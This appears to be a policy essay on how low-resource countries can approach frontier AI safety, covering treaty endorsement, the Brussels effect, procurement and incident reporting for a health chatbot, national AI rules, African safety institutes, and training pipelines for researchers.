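A more ambitious idea is for a small country to be the first to publicly endorse a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Several countries could also sign a preliminary agreement, or pass laws that allow ordinary uses of AI but forbid frontier development on their territory. Such laws are easiest to pass where there is no frontier developer to oppose them. Supporters hope that each public commitment will make the next one easier, until a great power can join without seeming eccentric.

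*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what an early endorser would be supporting. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft treaty prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty also restricts research that could lead towards superintelligence, but people could go on using today's AI.

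These limits would affect some low-resource countries more than one might expect. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it needs about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. At $2–3 an hour, the run would cost roughly $1.4–2.1 million. India could easily afford that, and Nigeria might want to spend it on a large model for its own languages. The chip limit would also affect safety researchers. Loading the leading open model takes more than sixteen H100s, so a laboratory that studied it would have to accept inspectors.

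An early endorser would have little power over the terms. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement, though it might later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join because of the two powers' influence, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a last resort. Under this plan, the signature of a country like Laos would matter after the two powers had agreed, and it is not clear that it would help persuade them to negotiate.

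It would matter then because a ban that covered only the two leaders would leave the next country free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years. Companies could look for a country outside the agreement, and some governments already compete for data centres with tax holidays. A law against frontier training would rule out one possible location, but governments that are trying hard to attract data centres would give up investment by passing it.

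The nearest precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which non-nuclear states negotiated and which came into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that AI is less entrenched in military planning than nuclear weapons, and that a crisis might suddenly make governments look for a treaty to adopt. One with forty signatures would then have an advantage over one that nobody had signed. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist today. For a foreign ministry that can spare a good lawyer, endorsing a treaty takes little effort and could prove useful in such a crisis, but the country is unlikely to gain anything from it in the meantime.

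### Why the Brussels effect may be weak for AI

In principle, a country can set rules for its own market without the consent of the US or Chinese government. Such a rule will change what people get in other countries only if two conditions hold. First, the developer's profit in that market (*R*) must exceed the cost of meeting the rule there (*C*), or the developer will leave. Second, the cost of keeping a separate version for that market (*S*) must exceed the cost of applying the rule everywhere else (*W*), or the developer will not apply it worldwide.

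Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied the EU's draft AI Act and tentatively concluded that companies would follow parts of it outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought large American companies were especially likely to follow parts of it abroad if they had systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, has since argued that the second condition usually fails for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe his comparison with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. To obey the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and they then had no reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers a full risk assessment and Guatemalan customers whatever documents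 Guatemala requires. Separate documents cost little to produce, so *S* is close to zero.

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Iradukunda, writing for the Kenya-based ILINA Program, argues in reply that the measures in the code's safety chapter all act on the model itself. A company that signs the code would then have to build a second model to avoid them outside the EU, which would cost far more than writing a second set of documents.

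The measures support this only in part. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists examples of what a company may do to bring a risk down to an acceptable level before it proceeds. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained without detailed instructions for making a nerve agent is less useful to a poisoner in Nigeria as well as in France. Protecting the model's parameters from theft also helps everyone, since a stolen copy works anywhere. But ALLAI also lists staged access, which a developer can apply country by country.

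Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how companies build the models. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the code adds to what developers would do anyway. If a company already filters its data because it fears lawsuits in California, the code did not cause that filtering. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

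The Brussels effect has been weaker since 2022 than forecast. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds it less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that governments elsewhere have adopted Europe's language of "trustworthy AI" but mostly not its rules, because those rules require companies to pay auditors and write long technical files before they launch. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* offers a more favourable interpretation, in which the EU and other regulators learn from one another instead of competing to export their rules. It is early to judge the effect on frontier models, because the European Commission could demand information, inspect models or order recalls only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

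### What this means for a small, poor market

The first condition fails for most low-resource countries acting alone. If a developer makes $2 million a year in Laos and a Laotian rule would cost it $20 million in retraining, it will stop selling there, or it might do nothing and let people reach the model through a virtual private network.

A country without frontier AI developers can still benefit from rules made elsewhere. If European pressure leads a developer to change a model, everyone gets the changed version, and Laos pays nothing for it. How much Laos benefits depends on the safeguard, though. Filtering the training data protects people in every language, but a model that refused a harmful request when European testers tried it in German may still comply in Lao.

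European rules can also cost poor countries money, as *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes. A Guatemalan company that sells AI products in Europe has to comply with the Act, which takes staff and equipment it may not have. Once it has paid to comply, it has a reason to lobby for the same law at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. Guatemala could end up with rules designed for much richer countries without having debated whether they suit it.

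Documents that only describe a model may be more useful to importing countries than the debate over the Brussels effect suggests. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that every European safety report include a standard summary of the model version tested, the evaluators' access to it, how they tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, the statistics they used and the hazards they covered. Regulators elsewhere could use the summary to decide whether to run further tests. Christoph thinks this would help most in countries that import AI. A Ghanaian official, for example, could see within minutes that nobody had tested the model in Twi, but would still need a colleague who could run that test.

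That colleague's results could then go to the EU's AI Office. Schwab and colleagues report Iradukunda's suggestion that a country keep a database of serious AI incidents, sort them by the categories of harm in the EU code, and share it with the Office. The Office can question the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict its sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. The Act addresses risks to the European market, so the country would have to show that the fault could cause harm there too. This would be easy for some faults, such as GPT-4 giving advice on terrorism in Zulu.

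Reporting test findings to the EU's AI Office is the most practical form of outside influence open to a poor country. It needs a small testing team and one well-written report, and it is backed by the threat of losing access to a market of 450 million consumers. Iradukunda also notes weaknesses. The AI Office has too few staff for its mandate and may handle complaints from Berlin before those from Accra. In arrangements like this, the better-resourced partner tends to choose the agenda and the methods.

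Countries could also combine their market power, for instance by requiring the same test results before any of their governments buys a model. They would first have to agree on which models to cover, and existing laws are a poor guide because they set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while South Korea uses 10^26 as one of three criteria, all of which a model must meet. A model between those figures falls under the EU's strictest duties but outside the Korean category.

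### Leicht's objection

Some critics think that all of this effort is a mistake. The policy writer Anton Leicht made the case in 2026 against campaigners who try to use countries outside the frontier as levers on American and Chinese developers. The argument of Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, has three premises:

1. Pressure from outside does not change how companies develop frontier AI.
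2. Attempts at such pressure harm the cause of AI safety, especially in the United States.
3. They also cost safety advocates credibility in their own countries.

He concludes that advocates should help these countries cope with AI instead, by preparing for misuse and making deployment go well.

For the first premise, Leicht points to the AI Act. Whenever one of its provisions becomes too burdensome, he expects developers to appeal to the US government, which can use trade measures. The rules did best when few politicians were paying attention and officials could settle the details among themselves, and AI is now far too prominent for that. He sees even less hope in the UN, where a campaign for "red lines" asks governments to ban the most dangerous uses and abilities of AI. He credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with admitting in a paper that coercion would require middle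 powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. But he thinks no alliance of such different countries would hold together, since each would gain by defecting.

Recent events partly support his view. The US commerce secretary linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules, and World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that the EU later postponed the most consequential parts of the Act, though public sources cannot show how much the American pressure contributed. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a delay, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Parliament's dates were December 2027 for high-risk systems and August 2028 for those already covered by product safety laws.

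However, the delay concerns systems such as hiring software. The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and Leicht grants that the Act's weaknesses apply least to this part and that the code's safety chapter implements it well. He predicts that Europe will back down when enforcement hurts. He also doubts that the transparency Europe obtained adds much to what California's Senate Bill 53 already requires. That is a fair challenge, but it is weakened because regulators outside California cannot count on seeing what its companies report.

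There is less evidence for the second premise. Leicht says American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas, and that openly announcing a plan to constrain the United States has made treaties harder to get. He cites no polls and no vote that changed as a result. He also says most powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of the red lines campaign, in which case it can hardly have turned them against AI safety. The danger of backlash is greater for proposals as aggressive as the one from Conjecture and ControlAI than for a Kenyan delegate's request for tests in Swahili.

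The third premise is that ministers stop listening to advocates who ask their own government to use its scarce influence in Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Those advocates then lose their say on matters where they could have helped, such as national AI strategy. Global campaigns also take money and talent away from that work. This part of the objection applies fully to poor countries, since the official who drafts a treaty endorsement in Vientiane may be the only one who could have written the rules for buying AI.

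Much of the rest of Leicht's argument assumes a rich country. He expects criminals to target the populations of rich middle powers, sees rearmament in Europe and parts of East Asia as an opportunity for defensive technology, and criticises safety advocates for being cool towards European computing clusters and frontier models. Only countries with a large role in making chips have what he calls real leverage, and he thinks using it would be economic suicide. Laos has no such leverage, and it has no plan for a frontier model that its safety advocates could obstruct.

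His alternative applies to low-resource countries better than his diagnosis does. The ransomware attack on Costa Rica showed that criminals do not attack only the richest targets. He worries that AI will move income from domestic workers to American companies that their governments cannot tax, and a country that depends on call centres is more exposed to this than France is. His concern about wars that break out when one side gains a temporary advantage is at least as relevant to the Sahel as to Europe. He also thinks that far too many bright people who want to help their home countries work on American policy or frontier AI development instead, and he attributes much of this to mentorship programmes that until recently offered few other projects in international governance.

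Schwab and colleagues add that most governments have already made the pivot that Leicht recommends. Almost everything they found in twenty jurisdictions governs the use of AI, through procurement, public administration, online platforms and banks. His criticism therefore applies more to campaigners and their funders than to ministries. It also doesn't rule out influence without coercion. A country that tests models for its own clinics can send the results to the developer and the AI Office at little extra cost and without sacrificing any national interest.

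### Four possible futures

How much this matters depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment sort the possibilities into four scenarios, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. They write for middle powers, so the last column of the table applies their scenarios to a poor country with no important place in the supply chain.

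| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Position of a poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Needs American permission to use the best models and has little to offer for it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Gets strong models cheaply, as do criminals and rebels |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Uses weaker models but has time to negotiate for better ones |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Has time to test, buy and adapt cheap models |

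Late 2026 has features of two of these scenarios. Progress is fast, and the best open model trails by about three months on general tests, which points to Transform or Die. The American cut-off in June was a preview of Chokepoint World, where the authors expect the US government to restrict the strongest models because of their military and cyber abilities.

The value of the external routes depends on the scenario. With a large premium, a few companies hold everything that matters, so a treaty needs few signatures and a poor country's support adds little to it. Such a country should use its votes to bargain for access, as Pakistan is doing. With a small premium, many more groups can build or run dangerous systems, and a European rule that binds the leading American companies does not cover models that people have already downloaded. A ban would then need almost every government's cooperation,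 which gives each of them more bargaining power. Preparing for misuse is worthwhile in all four scenarios but most urgent in Transform or Die.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that controlling a bottleneck in the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future. Two African governments hinted at such control in their September speeches, when the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to its cobalt and South Africa mentioned its critical minerals. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, so it can move the price. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries and chipmakers need very little of it, so a Congolese export ban would stop car factories long before it slowed AI training.

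## What these countries can govern at home

A government that cannot influence a foreign AI company still has authority over the people in its country who buy, install and use the company's products. It signs contracts, licenses clinics and banks, and sets rules on who may hold patient records.

Suppose the health ministry that wants a chatbot for its rural nurses plans to use it in 1,000 clinics, an American company trains the underlying model, and a local software firm builds the nurses' app.

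### One chatbot, six kinds of control

The ministry has the most power before it signs the contract, because it can still refuse to pay. It can demand test results in the nurses' languages, notice before the model changes, and logs of the chatbot's answers to each nurse. Schwab and colleagues describe a Japanese guideline from 2026 that works this way. Government bodies that buy generative AI go through check sheets with the supplier and verify the system before release and again after a major update.

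Purchasing matters more than national AI strategies suggest. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a UN Development Programme (UNDP) report on eleven countries and territories, finds that officials settle many of the most important questions about AI in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates, often without clear guidance. In Trinidad and Tobago, the people UNDP consulted saw procurement as a way to govern AI before any law is in place.

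Small countries may struggle to get the terms they want. Drawing on his time as a technology minister in the Maldives, Shareef writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a small state may find only two credible suppliers for a national system, and that its contract is a "rounding error" to a global company. If the developer refuses to give notice of changes, the ministry could instead ask the local firm to use an open-weight model, which stays the same until someone installs a new version.

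The ministry can also put duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, which here are its own clinics. It might order nurses to check every dose against the printed guideline and forbid them to use the chatbot for newborns. Such rules cost the developer nothing, so it has no reason to leave the market over them. But they take up some of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save the nurses.

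Sector regulators, such as a medicines authority or a central bank, can often act without a new law because they already supervise the organisations involved. Schwab and colleagues examined five sets of guidance on AI for financial firms. None is a statute, but 15 of the 21 provisions come from bodies with enforcement powers, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's note risks its licence. Health regulators have done less. Only Singapore, of the twenty jurisdictions in the study, had health-sector rules that qualified, so our ministry would find few examples to copy.

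The ministry can also require incident reports. For example, a clinic might have to tell the medicines authority within 72 hours when a patient suffers serious harm after a nurse followed the chatbot's advice. Governments often save effort by reusing an existing reporting system, but these systems still require reports only for the events they were designed to cover. A rule that covers only data breaches or outages would not require anyone to report a wrong dose.

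A clinic that expects punishment for a mistake will hide it, so India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalty. The ministry could penalize clinics only for concealing mistakes. It also needs someone to read all the reports together, because a pattern such as the chatbot repeatedly confusing the same two drugs may be noticeable across fifty reports but not from the one wrong dose that a single clinic sees. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that assigns any body to combine reports across different models and companies.

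Data protection law applies because nurses will type their patients' symptoms into the app, which may send this information to a foreign data centre. The regulator can make the supplier remove names, delete old questions and keep patient data out of training. Segun and colleagues report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have a data protection law, though they describe enforcement as weak, and that 39 have a law on cybersecurity or cybercrime. These laws protect patients' privacy but do little about bad medical advice.

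The last kind of control is cyber defence, which is the closest to the resilience work that Leicht recommends. A chatbot with access to medical records gives attackers another way in. The ministry needs the same ordinary security that Costa Rica needed in 2022, plus a separate account for each clinic. India's national cyber response team requires organisations to report AI-assisted attacks within six hours.

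### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Few governments have used these powers to make binding rules. The best evidence is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions. Three are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), three in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Peru), and five in South and East Asia (India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). The rest are Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the sample is not random, and it includes none of the world's poorest countries.

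Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI, and extracted every provision in four areas:

- duties to assess systemic risks, meaning risks that could disrupt a whole sector or lead to a serious incident;
- evaluation of models, and verification of what companies claim about them;
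- prohibitions, and monitoring to detect breaches of them;
- reporting of serious incidents.

They left out defence, court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies.

Most surveys cannot distinguish a country that has no rule from one that nobody checked. Schwab and colleagues recorded a rule as absent only after a researcher had searched every type of official source and an outside expert had reviewed the result without naming anything further. They recorded 382 provisions and confirmed 205 absences.

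Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Coverage looks much better when non-binding provisions are also counted. Sixteen jurisdictions then have provisions in at least three of the four areas according to the paper's abstract, or fifteen according to its conclusion. Taiwan probably explains the difference, because the summary table lists evaluation provisions for it that the text says it lacks.

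The gap between regulatory activity and legal force is clearest in evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to carry out a binding evaluation duty, but in their chapter on evaluation they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. No low-resource country has one by either count. Ninety of the 136 provisions let organisations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

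The other areas have similar gaps. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk require anyone to send the risk assessment to a named authority. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify how to detect a breach. Only 27 provisions cover incident reporting, and just three set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

These numbers describe what is written, not what happens in practice. Japan has no binding provisions, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In countries with weak regulators, the numbers probably overstate how much is regulated in practice, because a binding provision may have no effect. The four areas come partly from EU, OECD and G7 documents, which helps explain why the EU covers them so well.

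### Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile each have a bill that would put binding duties on the companies that supply AI models. None had passed by the end of July 2026.

| Country | In force | Pending | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A national strategy and a code of practice, neither binding | A 2026 bill that would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers | The strategy promises an incident-reporting channel that does not exist yet |
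| Nigeria | Nothing specific to general-purpose AI | A 2025 bill on the digital economy | The bill has no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents |
| Brazil | 18 binding provisions on courts, elections and crime | A general AI bill from 2023 | Rules for most other sectors depend on the bill |
| Chile | Nothing specific to general-purpose AI | A 2024 bill | The bill has no duty to report incidents |

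Brazil's courts offer the most useful precedent for our health ministry. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, issued a resolution on their use of AI. It requires audits of impact assessments, and courts must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours or face orders to correct the problem. These are the only single-sector rules in the study that cover all four areas. The Council could issue them without a general AI law because it was regulating its own institutions, and a health ministry usually has much the same authority over public clinics.

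In Chile, a long AI bill has achieved less than a recommendation from the consumer agency. One Chilean expert said that the government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Two experts expected the bill to go no further in its current form, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

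The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would have a regulator accredit independent AI auditors. This makes sense only if there are auditors to accredit, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard found only a handful of independent audits, which suggests a shortage. Until more auditors exist, organisations may treat accreditation as paperwork.

Schwab and colleagues think that governments can close several gaps without waiting for an international agreement. They could assign a monitor to an existing prohibition, add a deadline and a consequence to a reporting rule, or give a testing institute the power to act. The Dubai International Financial Centre did something like this when it set up a certification scheme in 2026 to support restrictions it had imposed in 2023. Such amendments take few resources, but they help only where a rule already exists, so Nigeria and Chile would have to start with a contract or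 guidance from an existing regulator.

### African strategies and safety institutes

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024 with fifteen action areas, one of which covers technical standards for safety and security. According to Segun and colleagues, the strategy also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and for experts to assess what AI means for peace and security. The Union has since appointed an advisory group to make that assessment. ScienceAfrica's *ACTS Launches AI Institute to Lead Responsible Innovation* reports that governance and training are planned for 2025–26 and core AI projects from 2028. Implementation depends on member states, and Segun and colleagues note that the strategy contains little on technical measures, such as systems for detecting disinformation.

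They found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African states assessed (26.8%). The test was easy to pass, since a government document, a government action or an initiative by a private group was enough. Only Kenya had all three. The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, so they miss nearly everything governments have done since chatbots became common. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* announced a second edition of the underlying index for July 2026, which should be a better guide to current activity.

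More recent strategies would not necessarily be better. Rwanda's AI policy, which recommends procurement guidelines, is still relevant to a ministry buying a chatbot. South Africa published a policy framework in 2024 with a provisional section on safety and security, but the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Schwab and colleagues found nothing else in South Africa that met their criteria.

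When Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. On 28 September that year, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The hub has British and Canadian public funding (AI4D, 2025, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*), but it is a university laboratory with no regulatory power.

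Eswatini has come closer to a state institute. *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the country's standards authority and an organisation called AICE Africa launched a centre on 27 October 2026 to assess and certify AI systems. Certificates from such a centre could be useful to our ministry, which might require one from every bidder. But the laboratory that would test AI systems against local conditions has only been proposed.

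Several plans also cover the whole continent. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports on talks between the Kenyan and French presidents. Wiaterek and colleagues propose that the Africa AI Council, which governments and their partners endorsed in Kigali in April 2025, set up a permanent safety task force. Any of these bodies could share the cost of testing among many governments, but they might compete for the same few specialists and donors.

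### Who would enforce the rules

A ministry could write an excellent contract and still fail to notice when the supplier broke it. Shareef estimates that a data protection authority in a small island state has one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. He also writes that officials keep services running by quietly ignoring laws on where data must stay. A regulator with three technical staff will probably not enforce a data rule if doing so would leave clinics without a service.

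More staff would solve only part of the problem. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) lists rigid procurement rules, weak coordination, skills gaps and a lack of continuity among the obstacles that slow digital projects even where the technology is available. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports that work on AI safety in Rwanda revealed a need for clearer coordination over AI risks and who should deal with them. In our example, a nurse might report a dangerous answer to her district office. If nobody there knows whether to call the ministry, the medicines authority or the software firm, the other 999 clinics will go on using the same chatbot.

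Laos faces this problem on a national scale. *AI Governance in the Lao PDR* (Orlowski) summarises a roundtable in Vientiane in October 2025, where officials, educators and business people discussed the country's draft AI strategy. The draft has seven pillars and covers AI adoption in nine areas, from agriculture to tourism. It also reports shortages of skills, data and infrastructure. Laos ranks 125th of 172 countries in an index of government readiness for AI.

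The participants split about evenly over whether to pursue many goals at once or finish a few before starting others. Those who wanted to pursue many hoped to build momentum and attract foreign investment, while those who wanted to start with a few thought this was more feasible and less likely to overload the government. The compromise was a broad vision with most of the money going to data infrastructure, skills and governance.

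Introducing AI one area at a time is clearly better for enforcement. Deploying it in nine areas at once would leave the same few Lao officials supervising nine sets of suppliers. If Laos starts with health, they can use what they learn from the nurses' chatbot to write the next contract. Orlowski's suggestions for early successes fit this approach: updating data protection rules for AI, trying out systems in low-risk administrative work, and getting public bodies to be open about the AI they use. Laos can also save drafting time by adapting ASEAN's guide on AI governance, though it would still need inspectors.

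Orlowski's summary also lists training civil servants as an option, and UNDP has combined practical training for officials with its help on national AI strategies in Zimbabwe and Ghana. But general lessons on how AI works do little to help a procurement officer judge a supplier's test report. A better course would give officials a report with a serious flaw, such as tests run only in English, and measure how many find the flaw before and after the training.

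Staff turnover limits the value of any training course. An official who can read a test report can also get a better-paid job at a bank or abroad. The ministry can reduce the damage by training two people for each task and by writing the test questions, the pass mark and the date of the next check into the contract. A successor who has not taken the course can follow these instructions but not improve them.

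### Is policy work neglected?

Some advocates of AI policy work in the Global Majority think these weaknesses allow a small effort to achieve an unusual amount. Very few people who know about AI safety comment on draft policies in a country like Lesotho, so one well-argued submission may change how a ministry sees a risk. The writer does not need a large budget or an office in the capital. The advocates add that the state is often the most powerful user of AI in these countries, through its police, welfare offices and purchases, so even modest national safeguards could protect people if international agreements fail.

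AI policy as a whole is not especially neglected. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national AI assessments completed since 2024, with ten more under way. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council also plans to advise governments. Kenya signed a declaration on responsible AI and research with Anthropic in September 2026 (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026). The claim of neglect is more convincing for narrower subjects, such as how to test a model in local languages or what should trigger an incident report.

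Even where nobody else comments, a submission protects people only if the government accepts its proposal, adopts the document and enforces it. To use invented numbers, suppose a ministry has a 30% chance of accepting a clause proposed for a bill, the bill has a 20% chance of passing, and the regulator has a 30% chance of enforcing the clause. The clause then has a 1.8% chance of having any effect. If the same clause were proposed for the ministry's standard contract for buying software, the chances might be 30%, 80% and 50%, which gives 12%. The four stalled bills and South Africa's withdrawn policy are good reasons to expect a low chance of passage. Even at 1.8%, a submission that takes a week to write could be worthwhile, because the benefit might last for years.

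If one good submission can persuade a ministry on a neglected issue, a supplier's lobbyist may persuade it just as easily the following month. The ministry may also accept the text because nobody there has time to examine it. Advocates who want their clause to survive should find an official who understands the reason for it, and explain it to the successor when that official leaves.

Advisers are most tempted to copy rules when they have only a week and can find the EU's AI Act online. Shared incident categories are worth copying because they make it easier to exchange reports. But a duty to obtain an independent assessment has no effect in a country with no independent assessors. Before submitting a copied rule, an adviser should be able to name the office that would receive each document it requires and the person who would read it.

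The neglectedness argument is reasonable for small, practical documents that a ministry can adopt on its own authority. It is weaker for general AI laws, which attract more opposition and need a regulator that may not exist. One submission might improve our ministry's contract for the nurses' chatbot, but the ministry would still need staff to check whether the supplier keeps to the contract.

### Where a rule needs an engineer

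A lawyer can write much of a rule on chatbots without technical help, but needs that help for the parts that depend on a measurement. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on evaluation name a type of test but not the threshold a model must meet, so a supplier could comply by running the test, even if its model performed badly.

Suppose the ministry wants fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers to be dangerous. If it asks *n* randomly chosen questions and gets no dangerous answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 100 questions, the rate could still be 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 questions in each language, and they must resemble what nurses ask.

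Even a 1% rate of dangerous answers may be far too high. If each of the 1,000 clinics asks twenty questions a day, the chatbot could give 200 dangerous answers daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the ministry would need about 30,000 test questions per language with no dangerous answers, which is more than a small team can write and grade. An engineer would point this out before the lawyers wrote a standard the ministry can't test into the contract. The ministry could then set a looser pass mark and rely on other safeguards for the most dangerous topics, such as having the nurse check every dose.

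The contract also needs a technical definition of the "major update" that triggers retesting. A developer can alter a chatbot's behaviour by changing its hidden instructions or safety filters while the model keeps the same name, so the definition should cover changes to the model, the instructions or the filters. To catch changes the supplier doesn't announce, the ministry could ask the chatbot the same 300 questions every week. A rise from 3 wrong answers to 6 could easily be chance, but a rise from 3 to 12 probably means something has changed.

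When a clinic reports that a patient received the wrong dose, the model may have given bad advice, the app may have mistranslated it, or the nurse may have misread it. Investigators can tell which happened only if the app recorded the model version, the original question, the answer and the translation. Someone has to specify these records before the first clinic goes online, because nobody can recover them afterwards.

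The ministry could do all of this without a permanent laboratory. It could hire a university team for a few weeks, or share one with its neighbours through a regional body such as the Caribbean Community or the Pacific Islands Forum, as Shareef suggests. But it needs at least one official of its own who understands the results well enough to reject a supplier that fails.

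## Training students and early-career researchers

Officials need to be taught how AI tests work so that they can reject a bad chatbot. Okolo and Raji report that many universities in the Global Majority lack the computing power, up-to-date curricula and specialised teachers for advanced AI courses. Charities offer short courses, camps and fellowships instead. Most of these aim to train researchers rather than civil servants, and foreign donors fund most of them.

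### From a first course to a job

A computer science student in Ibadan who wants to work on AI safety would probably begin with an introductory course. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, a nonprofit that started in 2025, offers a free four-week online course on technical alignment, governance and careers, and is setting up groups on university campuses. Students don't need a visa to take a course like this, but they do need good English and a decent internet connection. Okolo and Raji put internet access at 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide.

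The next stage is a bootcamp, where participants work full time for a week or more and meet people already in the field. If the bootcamp is in London, a visa refusal can prevent someone from attending. The Nigerian hub hopes to bring two established bootcamps, ARENA and ML4Good, to Nigeria so that Nigerians can attend without travelling abroad, but the hub is too new to have a track record.

The next step is a first research project, which takes months and requires a mentor. Cahyawijaya was a lead mentor in a 2024–25 apprenticeship run by SEACrowd, a volunteer group that works on AI for Southeast Asian languages. He says that talented people in the region lack regular feedback from experienced researchers and rarely see a project through from idea to submission. The three teams he describes produced two workshop papers and a dataset of dialogues. Their projects were not about safety, but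 safety projects would have met the same difficulties. Apprentices had full-time obligations, and some burned out when one or two people did most of the technical work. Volunteer mentors got busy, and the lack of an end date sapped motivation, so the next batch has backup mentors and a fixed length of four months.

The student could then apply for a full-time research fellowship. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, one of the best-known programmes, and about 120 received offers. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the programme runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, and provides a $15,000 stipend plus $12,000 for computing. The stipend is good money in Ibadan, but it covers only three months. Leaving a steady job for the fellowship is much riskier for someone who pays a sibling's school fees than for someone who can move back in with their parents.

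The last stage is finding a job, and there may be none nearby. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey by a Brazilian researcher, finds no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical alignment. Jobs abroad can also be hard to get. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, a January 2026 post on an online forum, a Latin American asked whether they needed to move to the United States, since many influential policy jobs require citizenship. Working independently at home is difficult too. China Daily lists limited computing infrastructure, electricity shortages and lack of funding among the problems in Africa.

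The losses from these obstacles compound. If 60% of students got past each of the five stages (an invented figure), about 8% would end up with a job. Increasing the share who pass the first stage to 90% would raise that only to about 12%. And if there are no jobs at home, better courses will only train safety workers for other countries.

### Condor Camp in South Africa

Condor Camp began as a search for talented students in Brazil. In November 2024 it ran a week-long camp in South Africa with 24 participants. The organisers' report on the funding site Manifund gives most results as percentages, which are converted to head counts here. Eight participants (a third) applied for entry-level positions. All eight passed the first screening, and two (8% of participants) advanced to later stages.

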